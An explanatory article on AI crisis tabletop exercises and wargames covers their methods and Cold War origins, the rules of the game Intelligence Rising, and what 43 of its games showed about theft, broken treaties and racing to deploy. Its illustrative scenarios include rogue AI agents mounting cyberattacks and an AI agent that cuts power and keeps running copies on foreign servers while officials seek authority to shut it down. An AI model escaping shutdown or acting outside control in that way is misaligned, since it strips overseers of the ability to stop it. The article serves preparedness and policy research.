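# Tabletop exercises and wargames that simulate AI crises

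## What an AI crisis exercise is and how one is run

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency involving artificial intelligence. Participants usually meet in one room for a few hours. They play ministers, company executives or military commanders, hear about an invented crisis and decide what to do. Researchers, governments and AI companies run these exercises to prepare for events they have little experience with, such as AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) spreading through computer networks, or thieves copying a company's most advanced model.

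Two ideas recur in the scenarios: loss of control and race dynamics. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree, so the scenario writer has to choose how much control has been lost when the exercise starts. Race dynamics are the pressure on rival firms or states to move faster and spend less on safety because others might develop the technology first.

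The most common form is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which people in assigned roles talk through how they would respond to a crisis. In an example from Hurley, a journalist who covers corporate IT, a facilitator describes a ransomware attack and each team explains what it would do. A wargame has opposing sides, and each side's decisions change what the others face next. Practitioners use both terms loosely, and some competitive games are called tabletop exercises.

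### In the room

The facilitator, also called the game master, opens with a briefing on the state of the world and the players' roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI role-plays in which the facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to flesh out a role, and sometimes just listed the roles and left the players to read up on them. Players were supposed to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player gave only a 10% chance of happening. RAND, an American research organisation, wants less acting from its players, who represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it.

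Play then proceeds in turns. In each turn, the players receive a briefing, discuss it and make decisions. The scenario then moves forward in time, by about a week in one RAND exercise and by one or two years in Avin and colleagues' role-plays. Those role-plays ran for four to eight turns. In each turn, the players negotiated, chose some actions in secret and others in public, and then heard a "world update" from the facilitator.

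Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions lead to. Some exercises need little of it, because the organisers wrote the next turn in advance and the players' choices do not alter it. In others, the facilitator decides on the spot, rolls dice, or scores each action on a matrix according to the resources behind it. Where players might distrust a single facilitator, organisers appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate.

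One session that Avin and colleagues report shows how much the facilitator can shape the outcome. Three players, acting as presidents of the United States, China and the EU, reached a 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, press reports of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task) and 10,000 settlers due on Mars. The facilitator had decided both the pace of technology and the effects of every action. The outcome therefore reflects the facilitator's "world model", in Avin and colleagues' term, at least as much as the players' decisions.

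A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players say what surprised them, how well their role did and where they disagree with the way the facilitator resolved an action. Avin and colleagues regard this as the main check on the facilitator's biases. Some organisers add backcasting, in which they ask what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

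The organisers then write an after-action report describing what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND does this. Dedicated notetakers record each session, and the team compares the notes from several runs of the same scenario. It compared four runs of "Robot Insurgency", in which rogue AI agents mount a cyberattack. The team looks for the issues players tried to make sense of, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks (response plans written before a crisis that set out who does what) they wanted. RAND chose these headings when it launched the series, so its analysts are likely to find missing capabilities partly because they are looking for them.

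### Length, opponents and cost

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts exercises by size. In the smallest, the decision game, participants read a prompt, answer questions about it and defend their answers, but their answers don't change the scenario. A decision game takes one to two hours, needs the least preparation and works almost as well online as in person. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare, though one facilitator can often run it alone. Full-scale games last several days, sometimes more than a week, and can take from a few months to over a year to plan. They also need experts, adjudicators and notetakers throughout.

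Longer games provide more detail, but RAND keeps its sessions to two hours and requires no preparation from players so that the exercise can be repeated. If four different groups stumble at the same point, the quirks of one group are a less likely explanation. The scenario could still explain it, since all four groups played the same one.

An exercise of any length takes more work to run when it has opposing sides, because someone must decide what happens when their moves conflict. Intelligence Rising, a game in which states and technology firms compete to build advanced AI, took its facilitators almost 200 hours over 43 sessions, or between four and five hours per session. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame in the stricter sense because it has rival teams.

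Organisations that run many small games each year may lack the time to design new ones and so reuse old formats, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a journal on defence and strategy. This does little harm when the aim is to educate the players, but it is a bigger problem when the sponsor hopes for new ideas.

### Three purposes, and what each can support

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) names three uses for such games: to educate, to test a strategy before using it in a real crisis, and to identify problems that need research. These categories still work well for AI exercises, as long as one tracks which kind of conclusion belongs to which use.

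An exercise meant to teach is judged by what its players learn. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members, to help them engage practically with AI risks. Such a session can succeed even if the scenario is far-fetched. To show that it did, the organisers would need to know what the officials understood before and after, which cannot be learned from the record of their decisions in the game.

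An exercise that tests an existing plan allows firmer conclusions. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that he first asks clients why they want an exercise, and that he wants measurable objectives. A white paper that Hurley cites suggests measuring response time and correct escalation. Another practitioner warned that without objectives of this kind, people end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". A test can expose a definite fault, such as a decision that no one present has the authority to make. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the plan coped with one scenario on one day. Such a test also requires a plan, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

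Most AI crisis exercises so far have been run for exploration. Avin and colleagues draw on two earlier writers to explain when role-play suits this purpose. Edward Parson held that it suits problems in which outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the available options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. J. Scott Armstrong added that large changes should be expected and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. An AI crisis between rival states meets all five conditions.

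These exercises mostly produce questions and hypotheses. According to *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, sponsors who pose broad questions should expect areas for future analysis, while focused questions more often yield specific hypotheses. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that keeps an archive of wargame data, says wargames can reveal how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen.

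Avin and colleagues do cite some evidence that role-play can predict real decisions. In work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people, including experts, who only tried to imagine themselves in the parties' position. But unaided guesses are easy to beat, and the researchers could check the role-players' decisions against what the real parties had done. The result doesn't show that if three groups out of four choose to negotiate, there is a 75% chance that a government would.

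Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a finer classification by Bartels, a wargaming researcher, who divides games that inform policy into four types. AI exercises fit these types only roughly, and one session can belong to more than one.

- In a system exploration game, organisers draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop. Robot Insurgency is a fair example. Its players wanted quite different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, which put attribution (working out who or what caused an attack) at the centre of the problem.
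- In an alternative conditions game, organisers compare decisions made in different circumstances. Avin and colleagues did this informally when they varied the organisations and roles in their sessions to see which storylines emerged. The players changed as well, so the comparison is a loose one.
- In an innovation game, organisers look for options that break with current practice. RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercise, on AI and biology, leans this way: Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, drew from it proposals for monitoring proliferation and for earlier warning of biological threats.
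- In an evaluation game, organisers judge the players' actions against a standard. A company that rehearses an AI-assisted ransomware attack and times its staff against targets it set beforehand is running one.

### From the Cold War to July 2017

Prussian officers developed wargames in the late eighteenth century to teach military strategy. The political crisis exercise, in which players act as governments, took shape at RAND in the 1950s, where two divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both versions from the archives.

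RAND's mathematicians wanted a tool for testing strategies. In their game, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simplified economies. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb, which in the worst case destroyed 60% of a country's capital, 40% of its population and 30% of its forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, believed that judgement belonged in building the model, and that the player acted as "something like an analogue computer". Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both.

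The social scientists found the design ridiculous and made their own. Specialists played the governments they knew and could do anything the referees did not rule out as unreasonable. They submitted moves in secret, and the referees could leak or distort them on the way to the other side. A Committee on Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round occupied thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, almost full time for a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" among the players.

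*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may well be right, but the two games also differed in their players, rules, length and the power of their referees, and the archives do not establish why the mathematicians' players were so quick to bomb. Some of the contrast could be a design effect, meaning player behaviour caused by the rules, roles, scenario or facilitation rather than by how such people would act in a real crisis. A later RAND paper, *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971), described the dilemma for designers. Critics objected that nobody could replicate a free-form game, while a rigid one excluded any alternative its designers had not thought of.

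The social scientists' version is the one that spread. The State Department considered using it to train diplomats, and Davison took it to MIT, where Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Bloomfield (1959) admitted in *Political Gaming* that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games. Of 26 games played in this tradition between 1958 and 1972, two ended in nuclear use.

Exercises about AI are relatively recent. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an AI strategy role-play with almost no fixed rules. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews ways of thinking about AI's future, from novels to expert surveys, and finds few role-play scenarios and an unmet need for realistic ones. Over the first two years, Avin and his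 colleagues ran more than 30 events, each for 3 to 70 people. Like RAND's social scientists, they began with free play and relied heavily on the judgement of whoever ran the session.

### How a remark becomes a finding

Suppose that twelve people play the security cabinet of a medium-sized country. In turn 1, the facilitator tells them that power is failing in two cities and that an AI agent belonging to a domestic company may be responsible. The company cannot confirm it. The player acting as interior minister asks who has the authority to make the company switch the agent off. Nobody knows, though the justice minister guesses that some emergency law would cover it. The cabinet decides to ask the company to switch the agent off voluntarily, and a notetaker records that it is unclear who can order a shutdown.

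Turn 2 takes place two days later. The facilitator follows the script and announces that copies of the agent are running on rented servers abroad. The cabinet spends twenty minutes discussing whom to call, and the interior minister raises the legal question again. In the debrief, the facilitator asks what would have helped, and five players mention a shutdown power.

The organisers run the scenario with three more groups. Two get stuck at the same point. In the third, a player who is a lawyer names a statute that she thinks would authorise a shutdown, and the group moves on. The after-action report then states: "Participants identified the lack of clear legal authority to shut down AI systems as a critical gap."

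By this point, the players' question about who can order a shutdown is being treated as a gap in the law. It is useful to know that three of the four groups raised it. But the organisers wrote a scenario in which shutdown was the obvious move, left the law out of the briefing, and asked at the end what was missing. Their evidence shows only that most of these players did not know who could give the order. A government lawyer could quickly check whether anyone has that authority.

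## How Intelligence Rising is played

Teams in Intelligence Rising compete to develop radically transformative AI, the most advanced technology in the game. CSER's page on the game, which Shahar Avin developed at the Cambridge centre, defines this as AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare it to farming and the steam engine, and rank electricity one level below them.

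The designers have changed the game several times. The rules below are mainly those of the online version, which they used for 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Some details come from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game.

### Teams and scores

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. The first structured version, which Avin and colleagues presented in 2020, had eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each state, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each company. Players received one sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

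The designers tried other kinds of team in the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors who neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. They take this as evidence that a handful of teams can produce plausible stories. But the finding partly reflects the facilitator's view of which actors matter.

Each team has four scores:

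- Budget pays for hiring and for building up the other scores.
- Soft power lets a team shape public opinion, attract researchers, influence world events and pass laws.
- Hard power is military strength.
- Cyber power lets a team hack its rivals and defend itself against hacking.

Teams also have AI "talent", which in the online version represents researchers, data and computing power combined. Computing power became so contested that the designers later added a separate mechanic for it, at a participant's request.

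There is also a global stability score for the world as a whole. It starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when the United States and China act against each other or when nobody deals with the harms of new AI products. Avin and colleagues' version had a similar score called "world chaos", which also took into account that excitement about AI might distract states from inequality or climate change.

### The technology tree

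The technology tree is a chart of possible AI advances, and a team has to complete the earlier ones before it can attempt later ones. In the online version the tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, and one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. There are four levels, and at the fourth, basic research leads to two systems that count as radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised AI services that together can do almost any task.

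The slides show three cards from the first level of the language lane. "General Language Model" is a research paper and gives the team that completes it one extra point of talent. "Prompt Continuation" is a product and adds a point of budget. "Automated Propaganda" is a capability and adds a point of soft power. Because some research increases a team's capacity for more research, an early lead can grow. The tree also contains safety research, which draws on the same pool of talent.

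New applications can create "concerns", which are harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can act to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and leave states to deal with the consequences, unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. When government teams lag behind the technology, the game's design is therefore part of the reason.

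### One turn

A turn covers two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions and divides its talent among research projects without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn. Once all the teams have committed, the facilitator resolves all their choices together.

A policy action can be anything the players can describe. The designers allow only two per turn to make attention scarce, so a government worried about unemployment, an election and a rival's research has to leave something out. Over a ten-year game, a team gets ten policy actions. Teams can keep actions and research secret, although according to the slides at least one of the two actions must be public.

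The following turn is invented, but its four policy actions come from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples. It leaves out each team's second action for brevity.

In the first turn, the US government offers more visas to AI researchers. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa. Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games. The Chinese government secretly launches a cyber operation to infiltrate Alphabet, watch its research and copy the results. Alphabet also puts three points of talent into the General Language Model technology, and Tencent secretly puts in two.

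Research is the easiest part to resolve. In Avin and colleagues' version, a project gets one die for each point of talent, and according to the slides, a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^*n*. Alphabet, with three dice, has a 70% chance, and Tencent, with two, has a 56% chance. A fourth point of talent would raise Alphabet's chance to 80%.

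The facilitator has much more to decide for the policy actions. Three teams are trying to recruit researchers at the same time, and the facilitator must judge whether they are drawing on the same people. The slides do not specify how many dice an action receives or how large its effect should be. The Chinese operation calls for a private roll that takes both sides' cyber power into account. If it succeeds, the facilitator tells the Chinese team what it has learned and decides whether Alphabet notices. If Alphabet notices and the US government responds, the facilitator also decides how far global stability falls.

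The facilitator then announces the public events to everyone. Alphabet has a new language model, and teams can now develop Automated Propaganda. If a team develops it in the next turn, disinformation could become a concern, and global stability could fall further unless someone spends an action on it.

One such judgement can change the course of a game. In a Paris game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another facilitator might have decided that China would invest in making its own chips instead, and the players would then have spent the next turn on industrial policy rather than the threat of war.

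Some of these judgements became habits. When an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator usually asks for extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge by the company. Facilitators treat full nationalisation as acceptable in China, which may well be realistic but makes nationalisation easier for the Chinese team from the start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that facilitators differed in how they handled such attempts.

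The facilitator can also introduce events from outside the four teams, such as a breakthrough at a start-up or an independent discovery of something a team had kept secret. A team that stops its own research therefore cannot assume that progress will stop.

### Elections and treaties

The US team faces an election every second turn. A dice roll decides the result, but the facilitator takes into account the state of the economy, unrest over unemployment and any foreign interference. If the presidency changes party, the same players have to act as a president with different priorities. China's team has no such roll, so the rules make American policy less stable than Chinese policy.

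Players negotiate treaties and can put whatever they like in them. Once the parties have agreed, the facilitator can run an optional "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. The check sensibly makes a treaty with inspections harder to break than a bare promise, but it also offers every party a private chance to cheat, including those that had not thought of it. A facilitator who leaves out the check would probably see fewer broken treaties.

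### Winning, losing and the safety roll

The early versions had no formal way to win. The slides for the later game give a team two:

- One of its four scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn. A team with 7 in cyber power wins this way if its closest rival has 4 and cannot narrow the gap in the following turn.
- It safely develops AGI or CAIS.

Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops one of these two systems without sufficient safety measures.

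The slides list no victory condition for keeping a treaty or getting through a decade without a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. Cooperation can still prevent the collective loss, but a team does not win under these rules by helping a rival deploy AI safely. If a team sees a rival three points ahead, it has one turn to respond.

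When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asks whether it wants to delay because of the danger. If the team goes ahead, a roll determines whether the system is safe, with better odds if the team has done earlier safety research. Even in the most favourable case, where states have kept an agreement to wait until they are highly confident of safety, a roll typically still determines the outcome.

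If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure leads to a bad outcome for everyone. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. The world then survives 80% of the time if one team deploys, 64% if two do, and 51% if three do. Racing to deploy is therefore dangerous in this game even if no team has cut corners on safety.

Facilitators also varied in their methods for deciding how safe an advanced system was. The share of games that end well depends on odds a facilitator chose and on dice rolls, so it provides very little evidence about how likely a good outcome is in the real world.

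### How the game changed

The July 2017 role-play that gave Avin the idea had three players and "did not end well", according to CSER. The game stayed free-form until mid-2019. Players chose their own roles, which could include the military, academics, campaign groups or the United Nations. Avin and colleagues found that so much freedom made it hard to identify patterns across sessions.

In September 2019 the designers built the first structured version during a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted it to address specific questions, such as when a company would keep its research secret and whether states would pay for the harm their leading companies caused. It had four teams, fixed scores and a technology tree, which made games easier to compare.

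The new structure created new problems. Avin and colleagues found that the number of research options could overwhelm players, who then picked at random, settled for something good enough or headed straight for a distant technology. Many players also had little idea what a technology executive or the head of an AI lab cares about. In almost every game, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear. Under the rules in the current slides, teams must assign all their talent every turn. If the early games had the same rule, it would partly explain this behaviour.

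After a second workshop in February 2020, the pandemic forced the designers to move the game online. That April they began testing a version that used Google Slides and the chat service Discord. During the redesign they reduced the technology tree to two lanes and added the concerns and the formal conditions for winning and losing. CSER says such changes were meant to keep the game focused on its main purposes and make it easier to evaluate.

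In-person games resumed in 2022, with players following the online materials on laptops and phones. That year a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game's development. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research on governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so their results come from games in which government players had to work out policies without it.

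By March 2025 the game had a board version with cards and dice, which Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes. The company teams now represented firms such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the organisers could add Google or another company if there were enough players. This corrected a weakness that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had acknowledged in the 43 games, where only large companies had teams and start-ups appeared as outside shocks. An abbreviated game takes about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten the game had not worked well. He also prefers the board game to the online one because online players get distracted by email.

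The pace may have changed too. According to TIME, the Paris game had reached 2026 after an hour of play, and in 2027 a team deployed the AI that ended the game. Those dates are hard to fit into two-year turns, so the facilitators had probably shortened them. CSER also lists two free-form versions among its current formats, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Groups reported to have "played Intelligence Rising" may therefore have taken part in quite different exercises.

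### Why AI advances so quickly in the game

The designers of the first structured version made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they wanted players to conclude from the experience that progress might be faster than they had expected, and they wanted the political world to stay recognisable until the end of the game.

Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the game uses a fast timeline partly because nobody can convincingly play a president in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They added that a faster timeline made the game more dramatic, and that decision-makers would need to prepare if transformative AI was only decades away. They listed the speed as a limitation and said they pointed it out in every debrief.

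The designers later thought that the accelerated timeline had been surprisingly accurate. This was their impression in 2024, and they did not test it against a measure of progress. Even if they are right, the game does not give players evidence that AI could transform the world within a decade, because the designers chose its speed partly to produce that belief.

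## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Most of what outsiders know about how people play Intelligence Rising comes from Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In 2025 they published their reflections in *Futures* with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games. They describe players who stole each other's research, secretly broke agreements and raced to finish first. No team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI held it back over concerns that it might be unsafe.

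### Three facilitators' recollections

The project encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. The form had space for the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, and for a ranking of eleven themes, such as agreements between states, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed it for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. Between about 15 and 26 games have neither a form nor a client report, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

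Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The three facilitators then separately listed their answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. They put their answers on virtual sticky notes and worked together to sort them into groups. The answers about recurring storylines and behaviours fell into twelve groups, which the authors list in a table next to the game mechanics they consider relevant.

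Writing the lists separately made it harder for one facilitator to sway the others. But the method cannot produce counts, so the authors write "most games" or "quite a few games". They do not publish the rankings of the eleven themes. The lists probably also overrepresent dramatic games, since a nuclear strike is easier to recall than an uneventful treaty. The authors acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the study. They also exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

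### Who played

Five of the games took place at conferences run by the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. These games had 20 to 60 players. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12 players, from groups whose members already knew each other: university courses (7 games), think tanks and NGOs (7), non-academic training courses (6), student groups (6), AI companies (4), academic groups (3), insurance companies (2) and others (3).

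There is no category for governments. Some of the people playing technology executives may have worked at an AI company, but few, if any, of those playing presidents and defence chiefs can have had comparable experience. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that he still wanted to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It also means many players had probably read the same literature on AI races as the designers, so when they acted out a race, they may have been repeating what they had read.

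### Theft, secrecy and national blocs

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Early on, teams mostly used cyber power to spy on rivals or sabotage their research. By the last turns, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and used it to steal the first bloc's work. This could happen even when companies and states had pooled their cyber power for defence, because a dice roll still decided whether an attack succeeded. Some victims learned only at the end of the game that they had lost their lead.

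Gruetzemacher and colleagues' table links the spying to the cyber power score, secret actions and technologies such as an autonomous cyber weapon. It also lists the conditions for winning. Players with a cyber score will look for ways to use it, and theft is attractive because it can replace several turns of research. A three-point lead in cyber power also wins the game outright. How often players steal therefore mainly reflects how useful theft is under these rules. How easily someone could steal a real company's model depends on that company's security, which the game reduces to a number.

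The paper also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armies. It suggests this is because military build-ups are public, while teams can often build up cyber power in secret. That explanation is reasonable for the real world, but in the game, teams can hide their cyber power because a rule allows it.

Most teams behaved better in public than in private. In one example, Microsoft, which took Alphabet's place in some games, signs a treaty against advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. The authors attribute such deception to the option of acting secretly. The rule that at least one of a team's two actions must be public may also contribute, because a team can easily use one to do something respectable in the open and the other to do something more useful in secret.

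Teams also tended to divide by country. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most turns around the same table and chose their actions together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American teams also cooperated, but with more bargaining. The companies wanted favours such as light regulation, and they went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. In later turns, China often nationalised its company, while the US government tended to settle for a public-private partnership that left the company in charge of deployment.

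Some division of this kind was likely, since the game has two teams from each of two countries. But the victory rules discourage it because a team wins alone, so the players seem to have shaped this pattern more than they shaped the others. They expected Beijing and Tencent to act as one, and they played accordingly. Most of them came from Europe or North America, so that expectation may not be accurate.

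### Slow governments and fragile treaties

Government teams mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies automated jobs on a large scale or pursued radically transformative AI. In the table's example, global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that acted firmly on AI safety early in the game sometimes turned to other goals later.

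The designers built some of this lag into the game, and the limit of two actions per turn makes it worse. By the end of the fourth turn, a government has had eight actions to deal with new harms, foreign rivals and the economy. The American team has also had two elections, and it often spent the turn before an election trying to win it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that government players lacked imagination and struggled to come up with effective regulation. This is the more interesting finding because many of them were training for careers in this field. But they had about half an hour per turn and spent much of it negotiating, so they may have lacked time rather than ideas. The study leaves out games played with the later policy tree, which could help separate these explanations. If players with a list of policies in front of them still react late, a lack of ideas is not the main problem.

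Teams usually reached treaties late, if at all. Races often led to negotiations in the final turns, when players had little time left, and most of these talks failed. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, at least one team with a lot of AI talent usually cheated.

A treaty among four parties may well be broken even if each party usually keeps its word. If the two governments and two companies each have an independent 20% chance of breaking a treaty, the probability that all four comply is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so at least one cheats 59% of the time. The defection check probably makes cheating even more common.

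In the games that went best, states recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and negotiated treaties with strict verification. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting midway through. The authors suspect that this was partly due to the players' own convictions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Having such a team often helped but did not guarantee a good ending.

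### Attacks and deployment at the end

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind in AI attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a typical case described in the table, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI, and they launch a cyber operation to halt the project or steal the technology. Some attacks used conventional forces, and a few games included nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that military conflict never improved the final turns. It destroyed data centres, deprived teams of their researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a reason to deploy quickly.

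Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes many of the world's advanced chips, was another source of conflict. Chips were the main reason for Chinese action against the island in around a third of the most recent games, one of the few frequencies given in the study. Such action could end with the seizure of TSMC's factories. These disruptions slowed AI research but did not stop it, and they caused mistrust. According to the study, Taiwan did not usually decide the game.

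The authors attribute the attacks on the leader largely to fear. Without a treaty to protect other states afterwards, a rival's deployment of AGI can look like the end of a country's independence. Real governments might well feel this way. But the victory rules give even a team that isn't afraid a reason to attack. A team that is behind loses if its rival safely deploys AGI, and it also loses if global stability reaches zero. For a player who cares only about winning, an attack with a small chance of success is better than doing nothing. The games therefore can't show whether teams attacked out of fear or a desire to win.

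The same difficulty affects the study's most striking result. Facilitators almost always offered a deploying team the chance to wait, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept. Many of these players took AI risk seriously, and those playing companies had often spent the game telling governments how important safety was.

An example with invented odds shows how much of this the rules could explain. If each team's deployed system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome for everybody is 70% when one team deploys, 49% when two do and 34% when three do.

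Suppose Alphabet knows Tencent will deploy this turn. If Alphabet waits, the world has a 70% chance of a good outcome, but only Tencent can win. If Alphabet also deploys, that chance falls to 49%, but Alphabet can share the victory. A player who cares only about the world should therefore wait, while one who cares only about winning should deploy.

Most people care about both winning and avoiding catastrophe. Suppose Alphabet's players value their own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe world in which only Tencent wins at *v*. Deploying is then worth 0.49 to them and waiting is worth 0.7*v*, so they should deploy if *v* is less than 0.7. The threshold stays the same if more rivals deploy, because each additional deployment multiplies both values by 0.7. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a rival's victory is worth nothing to the team, so *v* is zero and the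 team should always deploy.

The limited number of turns adds to the pressure to deploy. Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI in the final turn, when holding a system back meant ending the game without deploying it. The result also applies only to the moment of deployment. In some games, players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS, and this often led to a better ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic", although it is the study's best evidence that players could resist the race.

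HvA, a university of applied sciences in Amsterdam, interviewed people who had played another AI game, a "megagame" in which many teams play at once. One player suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to pursue.

### One game from the players' side

Three players and the facilitator, Gruetzemacher, each wrote an account of an online game for people connected with AI Safety Camp, a training programme. The game was probably one of the 43. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

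The player for China had played before. He expected the others to be kind people who would want a happy ending, so he asked to play China and planned to outmanoeuvre them. He knew that a three-point lead in any score would win the game. China started with 5 points of cyber power to America's 4, and he began secretly building up more while appearing cooperative in negotiations.

The American players wanted a treaty, the "Singapore Agreement", under which the United States and China would each stop their own company from advancing AI capabilities and all safety research would be public. An early draft also required China to sign a no-hacking pledge and give up a point of cyber power. The player for China left that line out when he posted a revised version, and the American player, in a hurry, signed without noticing. The Americans had also expected the treaty to freeze the race, but Gruetzemacher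 then explained that companies outside the game, such as OpenAI, would carry on.

When China came close to winning through cyber power, one of the Americans told Alphabet that he would ignore any research it did on cyber weapons, which the treaty prohibited. Alphabet's player took the chance to go further and work on human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He wanted to do this secretly but did not understand how secret research worked, so everyone found out.

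China responded with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher told him privately that other countries would accept the use of force. The American team had already used both of its actions for the turn. One of its players offered to submit to Chinese rule to prevent a catastrophe, but the offer failed on a dice roll. The United States then retaliated with nuclear weapons and backed Alphabet's attempt to complete AGI, but the attempt failed. China gained a decisive advantage, spent years checking the safety of its own system and deployed it successfully.

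Several of the patterns from the study appear here, and the accounts show what caused them. The three-point rule gave China a reason to build up cyber power, and China's lead gave the Americans a reason to break their own treaty. They broke it openly because of a beginner's mistake about the rules. The facilitator's remark made a military attack seem acceptable. The American player later wrote that he should have realised sooner that a victory for another team was better than everyone losing. He had noticed during the game that he could stop caring who won, but thought this would spoil a competitive game. He wished for a version that all the players could win together.

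The ending also complicates the claim that no team ever delayed deployment, because China spent years on safety checks before deploying. It had time for these because it had already beaten everyone who might have deployed first. That may be why Gruetzemacher did not count this as a delay prompted by imminent danger.

### How far to trust the portraits of China and the United States

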